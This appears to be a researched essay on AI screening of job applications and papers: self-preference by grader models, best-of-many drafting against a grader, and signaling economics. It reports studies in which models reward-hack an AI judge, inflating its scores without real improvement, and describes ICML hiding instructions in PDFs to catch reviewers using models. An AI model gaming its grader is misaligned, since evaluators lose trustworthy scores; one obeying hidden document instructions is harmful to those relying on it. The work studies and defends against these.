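For each screening model, the researchers took the mark it gave a writer's letter and subtracted the average mark it gave all eleven letters for the same candidate and job. They averaged these differences over all candidates to get the gap. A gap of +0.2 means the screening model marks this writer's letters a fifth of a point higher than the average letter.

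With the resume visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest gap when marking its own letters, at +0.22, followed by GPT-5-mini at +0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at +0.14. The gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was practically zero. These figures overstate self-preference, because the other screening models also scored some of the same letters higher. The panel as a whole gave DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters +0.10, so the model favoured its own letters by about 0.12 more than the panel did. This difference was about 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and about 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

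By comparison, candidates whose resumes fitted the job well scored 2.12 points more on average than those with a moderate fit. When DeepSeek V4 Flash marked the same application several times, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.49, more than twice its self-preference. Unlike this random variation, though, self-preference consistently helps the same group of applicants. A tenth of a point can decide a close case but will rarely lift a weak candidate over a strong one.

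The letter had more influence on its own, with the panel's gaps ranging from −0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B to +0.45 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. As a screening model, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters about two places above the middle of the eleven, and ranked those of Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family, almost as high. The whole panel favoured both models' letters, so favouritism doesn't explain all of this, but the result suggests that a provider may not remove the problem by drafting with one model and scoring with another from the same family.

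A screening model can also be biased towards letters written by other models. When DeepSeek V3.2 was shown the resume, its rankings depended most on which model had written the letter. It ranked letters from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini highest.

### A gap between writer models

Pagan and colleagues then asked how often the choice of writer model would put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. They had each screening model rank the 50 candidates for a job by resume alone, and classed the top 25 as stronger and the bottom 25 as weaker. They gave the stronger candidates letters from one writer model and the weaker candidates letters from another, and counted how many weaker candidates rose into the top 25.

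Even when every candidate used the same model to write their application, an average of 8.2% of the stronger candidates, or about two of the 25, lost their places. The researchers subtracted this baseline. In the worst pairing, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, a further 7.3%, or 1.8 of the 25, lost their places. With GPT-4o-mini as the screening model, the worst pairings displaced 3.2 of the 25.

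The 1.8 figure is an average over nine screening models, only one of which had written any of the letters, so self-preference contributes little to it. It mostly reflects the low marks that screening models give to letters written by Llama-3.1-8B. An applicant using Llama-3.1-8B would do better with almost any other model in the study, even one the employer didn't use.

The researchers chose the two laptop models to represent people who can't pay for AI. That probably exaggerates the disadvantage, since many such people would use a free chatbot, which is easier than running a model on their own computer. The study also used no real job applications, since the researchers matched resumes to advertisements by the similarity of their embeddings. They had no human ratings of the letters, so they can't rule out that the favoured writers wrote better ones.

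### Recognition, names and style

One explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues tested this using news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans. They showed each model pairs of summaries, asking in one test which was better and in another which the model had written itself. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on examples from 500 articles. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose in line with recognition accuracy.

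The paper notes that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because fine-tuning may change other things about a model at the same time. The researchers tried to rule this out by fine-tuning models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting vowels. The resulting models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, which is consistent with a causal link but doesn't show how one would work.

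Models were also much worse at recognising their own writing when they saw one text at a time. Only GPT-4 could then tell its own summaries from others with any real accuracy, and it almost always denied having written a text, even when it had. Many screening tools mark applications one by one, which gives a model less chance to recognise its own writing than a test with pairs does.

Models may also react to the name on a text. When Panickssery and colleagues labelled the summaries in one of their two datasets with the wrong sources, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries that carried their own names. The labels made no clear difference in the other dataset or for Llama 2. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which putting a model's name on a text shifted preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote it. Claude favoured text labelled with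 its own name, while Gemini favoured text falsely attributed to Claude. Names can't explain the results for resumes and cover letters, because those texts carried no label, but names could matter if an application discloses which tool the applicant used.

The third explanation is that writer models tend to produce certain features, and screening models score letters higher for some of them. This requires neither recognition nor names. Pagan and colleagues measured 20 features of each letter, including its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the job advertisement, and estimated how much each feature affected each screening model's scores. With the letter alone, similarity to the advertisement had by far the largest average weight, at 0.83, compared with 0.30 for readability, the next highest.

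GPT-4o-mini shows how such a habit can look like self-preference. Its letters echoed the advertisement more than any other model's, at 0.59 standard deviations above the average. As a screening model, it gave this feature a weight of 0.60, the lowest of the nine. Multiplying the two gives its own letters a bonus of about 0.36 points, the largest that any model gave itself for a single feature when it saw only the letter. But every other screening model would have given those letters a larger bonus, because it weighted the feature more heavily.

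These measured features account for almost everything that the writer's identity could explain. With the resume visible, the job, the candidate's quality and each screening model's general strictness explained 90.6% of the variation in marks. Adding the writer model's identity raised this to 91.1%, while adding the measured features instead raised it to 91.0%. A hidden "fingerprint" that only a model could detect could therefore explain very little more. But this calculation pools all the screening models, so it tests why some writers do better overall. It is a weaker test of why a particular model favours its own letters, which is a much smaller effect.

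The style and recognition explanations are also compatible, because a model can recognise its own text only from features of that text. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by telling the screening model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the resume. This result fits recognition, but the instruction could also have made the model give less weight to style. Removing traces of the source would help if recognition were the main cause, but if style is the main cause, evaluators need to check whether the features they reward are relevant to the job.

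Similarity to the advertisement earned the most credit, but it is a poor guide to how well a candidate suits the job. All eleven writer models leaned more towards the advertisement's wording, relative to the resume's, when the candidate was a weaker match, so similarity was partly a sign of a weaker candidate.

### Why the two studies give such different sizes

A bias of up to 82% and a gap of 0.22 points are compatible because they are in different units. A forced choice between two summaries records which one the model prefers, but not by how much. A model that would always give its own summary 7.1 and the other 7.0 would choose its own every time and have a bias of 100%, although the scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

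The percentage is also easy to misquote. Pagan and colleagues write that models in the earlier study favoured their own resumes "67–82% of the time", but those figures are differences between two probabilities. The models chose their own resumes in 83% to 91% of pairs.

A model's preference also depends on how much other information it sees. Xu and colleagues showed the screening model only the summaries. Pagan and colleagues found that the panel's largest preference for any writer fell from +0.45 to +0.12 once the panel could see the resume. Real screening tools normally read the resume, so the smaller figure is more realistic for them. An evaluator who asks only for a short statement is closer to the setup Xu and colleagues tested.

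How much a model favours its own writing probably depends most on what that writing is compared with. The large biases are against human writing, and they mostly disappear when both texts come from capable models. Pagan and colleagues tested no letters written by people, so their results can't show whether newer models have become fairer to people who write for themselves.

Results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, suggest that the improvement isn't due to newer models. Its bias towards its own summaries over human ones was 68%. But when Pagan and colleagues compared its feature weights with the panel's average, using the letters alone, the weights appeared slightly unfavourable to its own writing, the worst result of any screening model. The tasks were different, so this isn't conclusive, but the model's age can't explain the difference between its two results.

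### Two commercial platforms

Both studies used models directly, without the software recruiters buy. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two such products, Manatal and Talenteria. The London-based campaign group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One member of staff applied for each role with a plain resume they wrote, then with one written by ChatGPT.

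The ChatGPT resumes scored higher on both platforms. For the technologist job, Talenteria gave the human resume between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, and the ChatGPT version between 4.4 and 4.57. Manatal gave the human version 28% in eight of ten attempts, and gave the ChatGPT version scores of 55% and 78%. Yet the ChatGPT resumes left out the names of employers and universities, and one still contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]".

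Talenteria (2026) replied that it had used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation at the time. The writer and screening models came from the same company and may have been closely related, so self-preference could have played a part. The researchers didn't test resumes written by another company's model, so we can't tell whether it did. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers also pasted the entire job listing into ChatGPT, while the human resumes were bare lists of education and experience. A person who had tailored their resume to the listing might have gained just as much.

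Talenteria itself gives this explanation. It denies favouring AI writing on purpose and says that a resume tailored to the job description "contains more matching terms and phrases", which agrees with Pagan and colleagues' finding about similarity to the advertisement. Talenteria has since moved to GPT-5 models, draws more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override the score. Manatal did not respond.

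The platforms' scores were also inconsistent. Talenteria gave the same human-written resume scores from 5.5 to 7.23 for identical legal officer listings. That spread is almost eight times the largest self-preference gap that Pagan and colleagues measured on a ten-point scale. In a later round, Privacy International set the interview threshold at 6, within that range. For an applicant near such a threshold, chance may matter more than whether the writing and screening models match. Adding phrases from the job description may matter even more, and an applicant can do that with any model or by hand.

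## Improving an application against the model that will grade it

An applicant who can see a score before submitting doesn't have to guess which changes will raise it. Students could buy such a preview long before they had language models. The program Turnitin compares student papers with a database of earlier papers, books and articles, and by 2011 more than 10,000 universities used it to detect plagiarism. From 2009 its owner, iParadigms, also sold students WriteCheck, which searched the same database.

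*Plagiarism betrayal?* (Murphy, 2011) reported that students paid $6.95 to check a 5,000-word paper and could submit revised drafts up to three times. iParadigms kept these drafts out of Turnitin's database so that the final paper would not match them when the teacher checked it. About 230,000 students had paid for the service by then. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, accused the company of "arming both sides in this plagiarism war".

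David Harrington, an economist at Kenyon College, tested WriteCheck while his college was thinking of buying Turnitin. He had found a book that he believed copied from *New York Times* articles. He submitted the articles to Turnitin as a student paper, to make sure the database contained them, and then gave WriteCheck the book's opening pages. WriteCheck warned that "a significant amount of this paper is unoriginal". Harrington spent a few hours replacing words with synonyms and rearranging phrases, and WriteCheck passed the new version. *The Effectiveness of Plagiarism Detection Software* (Schneier on Security, 2011) includes his account. He tested only one text, and the pass came from WriteCheck, not Turnitin itself.

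Chris Harrick, the company's vice-president of marketing, replied that WriteCheck was a writing coach. It highlighted doubtful passages but, unlike Turnitin's service for teachers, didn't identify the source they matched. This is a weak defence, because a student who has forgotten a citation needs the source, while the highlighting alone is enough for someone who wants to disguise copying. Elinor Accampo, a historian at the University of Southern California, offered a better defence in the Daily Trojan's *Credibility of Turnitin questioned*. She argued that anyone who did enough work to get around Turnitin would have written their own paper anyway.

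Turnitin, as the company was by then called, stopped selling WriteCheck credits on 20 November 2019 and closed the service on 30 June 2020 (*WriteCheck officially closed on June 30, 2020*). In *Supporting Originality From the Start*, the chief product officer, Schreiner (2019), said the service had become redundant because students could now check their drafts several times inside Feedback Studio, the product that universities buy. Students can still practise, but within the teacher's assignment, and the teacher can comment on the results. Harrington had similarly suggested in 2011 that the company should encourage teachers to collect several drafts through Turnitin.

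### Ten drafts and one submission

An applicant with access to the screening model can ask for ten versions of a cover letter, have the model score each one, and submit the highest-scoring one, so the employer sees only that version.

Suppose all ten drafts have the same true quality, and the model scores each at that quality plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The largest of ten such errors is about 1.54*s* on average. If *s* is half a point on a ten-point scale, the best-scoring draft scores about 0.77 points above its true quality on average.

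That is the practice score. The evaluator's model will make its own error on the same draft. If the practice errors and the real errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of *r*, a draft with a practice error of *e* has an average real error of *re*. Submitting the best of ten drafts therefore gains, on average,

1.54 × *r* × *s*

With *r* = 1, the real grader repeats every practice error, and the applicant keeps the full 0.77 points. With *r* = 0.5, the applicant keeps 0.38, although the practice score still shows a gain of 0.77. The table gives the gain for other numbers of drafts, as a multiple of *s*.

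| Drafts scored | Gain if *r* = 1 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 0.28*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 0.58*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 0.77*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 1.25*s* |

Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts, so a provider that caps practice runs to prevent it has to set the cap very low.

The formula counts only errors that differ between drafts. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a grader that adds the same amount to every score still ranks everything correctly. If a model overrates all AI writing by the same amount, all ten drafts score higher but the same one wins. The formula may also underestimate the gain, because an applicant who gets comments along with the score can use them to revise instead of hoping that a draft happens to score well.

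A private rubric lowers *r*. Suppose four habits of the model, such as giving higher scores to applications with numbers in the first sentence, contribute equally and independently to its errors. An employer's confidential instructions remove two of these habits and introduce two others with effects of the same size. The two graders then share half of the variation in their errors, so *r* is 0.5. If the rubric leaks, *r* returns to 1.

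Random variation between runs also lowers *r*, even when both sides use the same model, but it is a weaker protection. Suppose differences in wording shift the model's scores consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across drafts, and chance adds separate variation of the same size on every run. The correlation between two runs is then 0.5. Choosing the best of ten drafts gains 0.44 points, compared with 0.62 if the model always gave the same draft the same score. But an applicant can average out the random variation by scoring every draft 20 times, which brings the gain back up to 0.60. The randomness also makes the evaluator's marks less accurate for everyone, including applicants who never practised.

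In practice, the size of *s* depends on how much a model reacts to presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's resume in up to five forms, including padded and AI-polished versions. A program checked that the facts stayed the same. Six open models then scored each resume separately. Switching both resumes in a pair from the original form to the same new one changed the result of the comparison in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. The most accurate model put the stronger candidate first in 78.1% of pairs with a known answer, but its results still changed in 29.6% of cases. All six models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be more consistent.

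Software can automate the search for a high score. *Synapse* (2026) describes a resume tool that generates many variants of a user's resume, has a language model merge pairs of them, and favours the ones that best match a set of job postings. The highest-scoring variants pass unchanged into the next round, so the best score never falls. The tool computes this score itself, so it helps with a particular employer only as far as its errors resemble those of the employer's software.

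When a score rises only because of the grader's errors, without any improvement in the quality it is supposed to measure, the result is reward hacking. Applicants can do this without lying or even knowing it. For example, someone who writes ten honest letters and sends the one that scores highest may be reward hacking.

### One model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested repeated revision on 23 college application essays by real applicants. One copy of a model acted as the judge. It marked each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style, added an overall mark, and suggested improvements. A second copy acted as the author and rewrote the essay in response. The process ran for five rounds, first with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4.

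To measure true quality, the researchers hired 23 people through Upwork, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them marked each version using the same rubric as the judge. None of them saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then climbed and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both the judge and the human graders gave steadily higher marks for conventions, so the essays did improve in that respect. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after one round or later declined. With GPT-4, the judge was still more generous than the human graders, but the human marks rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish that.

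The gap also depended on how much of the conversation the two copies shared. Each copy could see either the last round or the last three. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the human ones, especially with three rounds. When one copy saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, because the unequal pairs had more history than the pairs that saw one round each.

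When GPT-3.5 was the author, a fresh copy of the judge that saw no earlier versions or comments gave the essays marks close to the human ones. Most of the inflation was therefore confined to the conversation in which the essay was revised. A university's screening model would normally be in the same position as the fresh copy, because it doesn't see the applicant's conversation with the writer model. The applicant's assistant would then report steady progress on an essay that the university's copy of the same model would not rate much higher.

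Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the fresh copy was the same model too, so identical parameters alone did not cause the gap, and the shared history also mattered. A shared provider that let its screening model read applicants' drafting sessions could recreate the problem, besides exposing private information.

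An applicant can also get around the fresh copy by starting a new conversation for every draft, and so practise on a grader much like the real one.

### Newer tests, on research papers

Two studies from 2026 used this arrangement in peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before a conference or journal accepts them. In both, the AI reviewer saw only the current version of the paper.

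In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) took 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences. They had one model, Qwen3.6-35B, review each paper and edit it in response to the review, for ten rounds. They gave the model three kinds of instructions. They also had it review the unedited papers repeatedly to see how much the scores changed by chance.

| Editing instructions | Score higher after ten rounds | Same | Lower |
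|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| No stated limit on changes | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

With cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers got a higher score, compared with 27% with no edits. The effect was real but small, at 0.2 standard deviations. It was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower. Allowing the model to invent results raised scores less than cosmetic editing did. The model rarely invented any and mostly added to the description of the methods, which may have introduced contradictions that the next review flagged.

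Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a clearer effect from a single rewrite. They gave a model a paper's text and an AI review of it and asked for a new version, which cost about $0.25 per paper. They tested 60 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, using two OpenAI models for rewriting, four prompts, and three reviewer models. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by a different company, also gave the rewritten papers higher scores, but the increases tended to be larger when an OpenAI model was the reviewer.

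Hatzel and colleagues adapted their "no stated limit" prompt from one in this study, removing the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes, and found no significant effect. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from deeper changes to the papers, but the two studies also used different models, which could equally explain the difference.

Baumann and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much practising on one grader helps with another. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. If those figures were *r*, and *s* were half a point, the best of ten drafts would gain 0.38 points with another AI reviewer and 0.12 with a person. They are not quite *r*, because they compare scores of different papers, so some of the agreement reflects true differences in quality. But they suggest that practising on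 a model helps much less when a person makes the decision.

So automated revision still raises the scores that newer models give, though not by much. Neither study had people grade the papers before and after the rewriting, so we don't know whether the other half of Pan and colleagues' result persists. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-REVal* (2025), which had human judges compare 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had most strongly preferred the AI-written one. The judges, who didn't know who had written what, chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%. These pairs were the most extreme cases, and each contained two different papers rather than two versions of the same one.

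### Google's tool for authors

Google now works with conferences to offer authors AI feedback before they submit. It first tried its Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on its Gemini models, with STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. They received a summary, a list of possible mistakes and a list of minor corrections. In one case, the tool found a "critical bug" that made a proof entirely wrong and that the team had missed for months.

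The machine learning conference ICML offered the tool in January 2026, and about 4,500 papers went through it. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report 869 survey responses. Among respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those whose papers had experimental results, 31% said the feedback led them to run new experiments.

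All of these conferences kept the feedback from reviewers, but they differed in how many rounds of feedback they allowed. Authors at STOC could send in revised versions, although first-time submissions had priority. ICML gave each author one run. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, limited each paper to one run, so co-authors could not take turns. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* that NeurIPS would not use the tool in any part of its reviewing. ICLR adopted the same two rules in September 2026, as Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues explain in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*.

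An author who gets only one run can fix the errors the tool points out but cannot use it to compare ten drafts. The author can still compare them with another model. One ICML author mentioned having already done two rounds with a competing paid tool.

STOC's trial had a different weakness. Two of its organisers, David Woodruff and Rajesh Jayaram, were also on the committee that selected the papers. STOC promised in its *Experimental Program* not to pass the AI reviews to the committee, but the organisers could see them. Authors could declare a conflict of interest with any of the organisers. The separation would have been stricter if the organisers had no say in the selection.

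### What reviewers may do with the same models

Keeping Google's tool out of the official process achieves less if reviewers consult Gemini or a similar model on their own. Reviewers often use AI. Baumann and colleagues examined 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which detection software had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated.

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A prohibited it. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish their review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A only if they were willing to review under it themselves.

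The organisers enforced the ban by hiding an instruction in every submitted PDF that told any model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed to work without AI. The conference rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule. The trick catches only people who give a model the PDF and copy out its answer, so the real number of violations was probably higher.

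ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows reviewers to use AI to help with the writing, but they must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. If the rule works, a person forms the judgement before a model can influence it, and authors gain little by tuning a paper to score well with a model. But the rule depends on reviewers being honest about the order in which they worked.

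### Telling improvement from reward hacking

Most gains in a practice grader's score probably come partly from better writing and partly from the grader's errors. Suppose the true quality of ten drafts varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the practice grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the highest is, on average, 0.77 points above the mean. About 0.28 of this is better writing and 0.49 is error. The applicant can't separate the two from the score, but a grader whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would, on average, score that draft only 0.28 points above the mean.

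Independent evidence of quality is essential. Wahi describes a working software system in which a change to a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started using words that the judge scored highly, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a cleaner test, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers trained a small model to satisfy a judge that was a copy of itself. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment, they used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge became no more lenient. Although the study trained a model rather than revising a single text, the control shows that the judge's reward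 caused the inflated pass rate.

Cover letters and research papers have no answer key to check a model's scores against, so human judgment has to serve as the comparison. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which human reviewers assess both the original and edited versions of many papers. The reviewers should not know which version is which, and several should read each one, because reviewers often disagree. The study should also have other models score both versions. If only the model the author practiced on scores the revision higher, the author has exploited that model's quirks. If other models also score it higher but people don't, the author has exploited a scoring tendency that the models share.

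Approval from people is stronger evidence, but smooth writing can impress them too. In hiring, an employer could check whether applicants with revised letters also do better on a supervised work sample. If the revision made the letters more accurate, scores for the revised letters should predict work-sample results better than scores for the originals.

Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting mainly added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. They concede that AI can make papers more readable, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved. Readers can check a repaired proof or a new experiment without trusting any score. This makes Google's results at ICML more convincing than a rise in AI scores would be, even though they come from authors' own reports, with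 fewer than one response for every five papers.

NeurIPS is running a randomised experiment on AI in peer review in 2026, but it varies only the help that reviewers get. A conference could test the help that authors get by offering the tool to a random half of those who want it and comparing the two groups' paper scores. The reviewers would have to work without AI, because otherwise higher scores might only show that the revised papers appeal to models.

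## What applications still reveal when every applicant has AI help

An applicant who submits the best of ten drafts has an advantage over one who submits the first. If every applicant does this, most of the advantage disappears. How well employers can then choose depends on what the improved applications still reveal about each applicant.

### Why a costly letter carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the example of education to explain how an action can reveal a quality that nobody observes directly. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies his argument to job applications. A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones if sending it is worthwhile only for the strong ones.

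Suppose a strong freelancer's work is worth 200 to a client and a weak one's is worth 100, and half of all freelancers are strong. Clients compete for freelancers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a strong freelancer time worth 40. It takes a weak one time worth 120, because they first have to work out how the job is done. Clients pay 200 to anyone with a tailored letter and 100 to anyone with a generic one. AI then cuts the time tailoring takes by three quarters.

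| What the freelancer keeps | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Generic letter | 100 | 100 |
| Tailored letter, before AI | 200 − 40 = 160 | 200 − 120 = 80 |
| Tailored letter, with AI | 200 − 10 = 190 | 200 − 30 = 170 |
| Tailored letter, after clients adjust | 150 − 10 = 140 | 150 − 30 = 120 |

Before AI, only strong freelancers tailor their letters, so clients are right to pay more for a tailored one. With AI, weak freelancers gain from tailoring too, so clients can no longer tell the two groups apart, and they pay everyone the average, 150. Nobody wants to go back to a generic letter, because clients would assume the freelancer was weak and pay only 100. Strong freelancers end up 20 worse off than before AI, and weak ones 20 better off.

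Tailoring still takes the weak freelancer three times as much effort as the strong one, but it deters the weak only if that effort also outweighs the 100 they gain by passing for strong. A client could try to restore the old level of effort by asking for four times as much tailoring. This works only if the extra tailoring takes the freelancer more effort, and a model can write four pages almost as easily as one.

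### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert tested the argument on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace similar to Upwork. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had a language model read a large sample of the proposals and answer nine questions about each, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job post. They then combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring.

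Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $25.67. Bids ranged from $30 to $250. In applications sent after March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Among hired freelancers, a higher score had once predicted a completed job with a five-star rating, but it no longer did.

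Proposal scores varied more than before, but they had become a poor guide to effort. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher. Among proposals written with the drafting tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, those that took longer tended to score lower.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a freelance market without informative proposals, where clients had only bids, reputation and other visible characteristics to go on. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than they did with informative proposals, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a change in practice. The researchers based the simulation on data from the same market before ChatGPT, which they used to estimate how much clients valued ability and what each job cost each freelancer to do.

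In the simulation, clients choose more by price. More capable freelancers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they struggle to match the lowest bids. Freelancers' visible characteristics do little to help clients judge ability, because they explain only about 3% of its variation. Average wages fall by 5%, while clients end up about as well off as before because lower pay offsets weaker hires.

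The simulation describes an extreme case, since clients in 2024 still put some value on a better proposal. Its estimates of ability are also based on the bids freelancers made and the time they spent on proposals. If some freelancers took longer because they had more free time, the estimates would wrongly count that as ability.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looks more closely at the launch of the drafting tool. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and clients couldn't see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. It measures tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter match those in the job post.

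Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Freelancers who had written more generic letters gained the most. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations started by the client) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Clients who had hired on the platform before adjusted more than those who had not.

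Clients also gave less weight to tailoring in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for these letters and by 70% for letters written with the tool. Freelancers who still tailored every letter by hand therefore benefited less from doing so. However, some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't detect. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the tool, so it may also account for part of the decline.

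Clients gave more weight to reputation instead, and its link with callbacks grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is compatible with the simulation, in which the overall hiring rate falls by only 1.5%. Most of the simulated change is in who gets hired, which can change even when the overall figures stay the same.

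### When employers use AI to write job posts

Job posts are signals too, because a carefully written one suggests that the employer is serious about hiring. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) describes an experiment in which a large online labour market randomly offered some of 181,962 new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post in June and July 2023. Three quarters of those who received the offer and posted a job accepted it.

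In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), employers who were offered AI help with writing job posts were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more hires. Some of the additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. The posts were also more generic, which made it harder for jobseekers to recognise a suitable job. In the 2024 draft, employers with access to AI received 106,565 more applications, with no increase in hires. In the 2025 version, the estimated loss to jobseekers is six times the value of the time employers saved.

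Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI does less harm when writers want to inform, as in job descriptions, than when they want to persuade. This experiment suggests that wanting to inform isn't enough to prevent harm. Employers gain from a precise post, but many of them accepted a plausible draft and skipped the thinking that would have made it precise.

### When help makes applicants easier to judge

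*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. Those who received help with the writing in their resumes were 8% more likely to get hired, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired.

Both findings can be true because the tools did different things. The resume tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, according to Cui and colleagues. Jobseekers still had to supply the content, while Freelancer.com's tool wrote the whole letter and tailored it to the job. Wiles and colleagues explain their result with a model in which clear writing helps employers see an applicant's ability but is not itself a sign of ability. For example, clumsy English can make it harder for employers to see that a programmer is capable.

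Galdin and Silbert's data fit this explanation. Before ChatGPT, clients were willing to pay for tailoring but showed no clear willingness to pay for more general qualities, including correct English and a professional tone. Correcting an applicant's grammar therefore doesn't affect tailoring, the more valuable signal.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) covers both cases in one model. AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' applications compared with non-experts'. For example, without help, an expert's application might score 7 and a non-expert's 5. If AI raises only the expert's score, to 8, the expert is easier to identify, but if it raises both scores to 8, the evaluator can't tell the two apart. Freelancer.com's tool was closer to the second example, because it helped the weakest letter writers most.

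The 8% figure also compares jobseekers who had help with competitors who didn't. Some of the extra hires may have come at those competitors' expense. If so, the benefit would shrink if everyone had the tool.

### When some applicants can inflate more than others

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, ask how an employer should choose when applicants differ in how easily they can make themselves look good. The employer sees each applicant's record, such as qualifications and work history. It doesn't see their remaining quality, *x*, so it asks for a report about it, which could be a cover letter or a take-home assignment. Reporting the truth costs nothing. An applicant who submits a report *r* above their true quality pays

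*c*((*r* − *x*) / *θ*)

where *θ* is the applicant's ability to inflate, and the cost function *c* rises ever more steeply. A higher *θ* makes the same exaggeration cheaper. The employer announces its hiring rule first, and applicants then choose their reports. Getting the job is worth 1 to every applicant.

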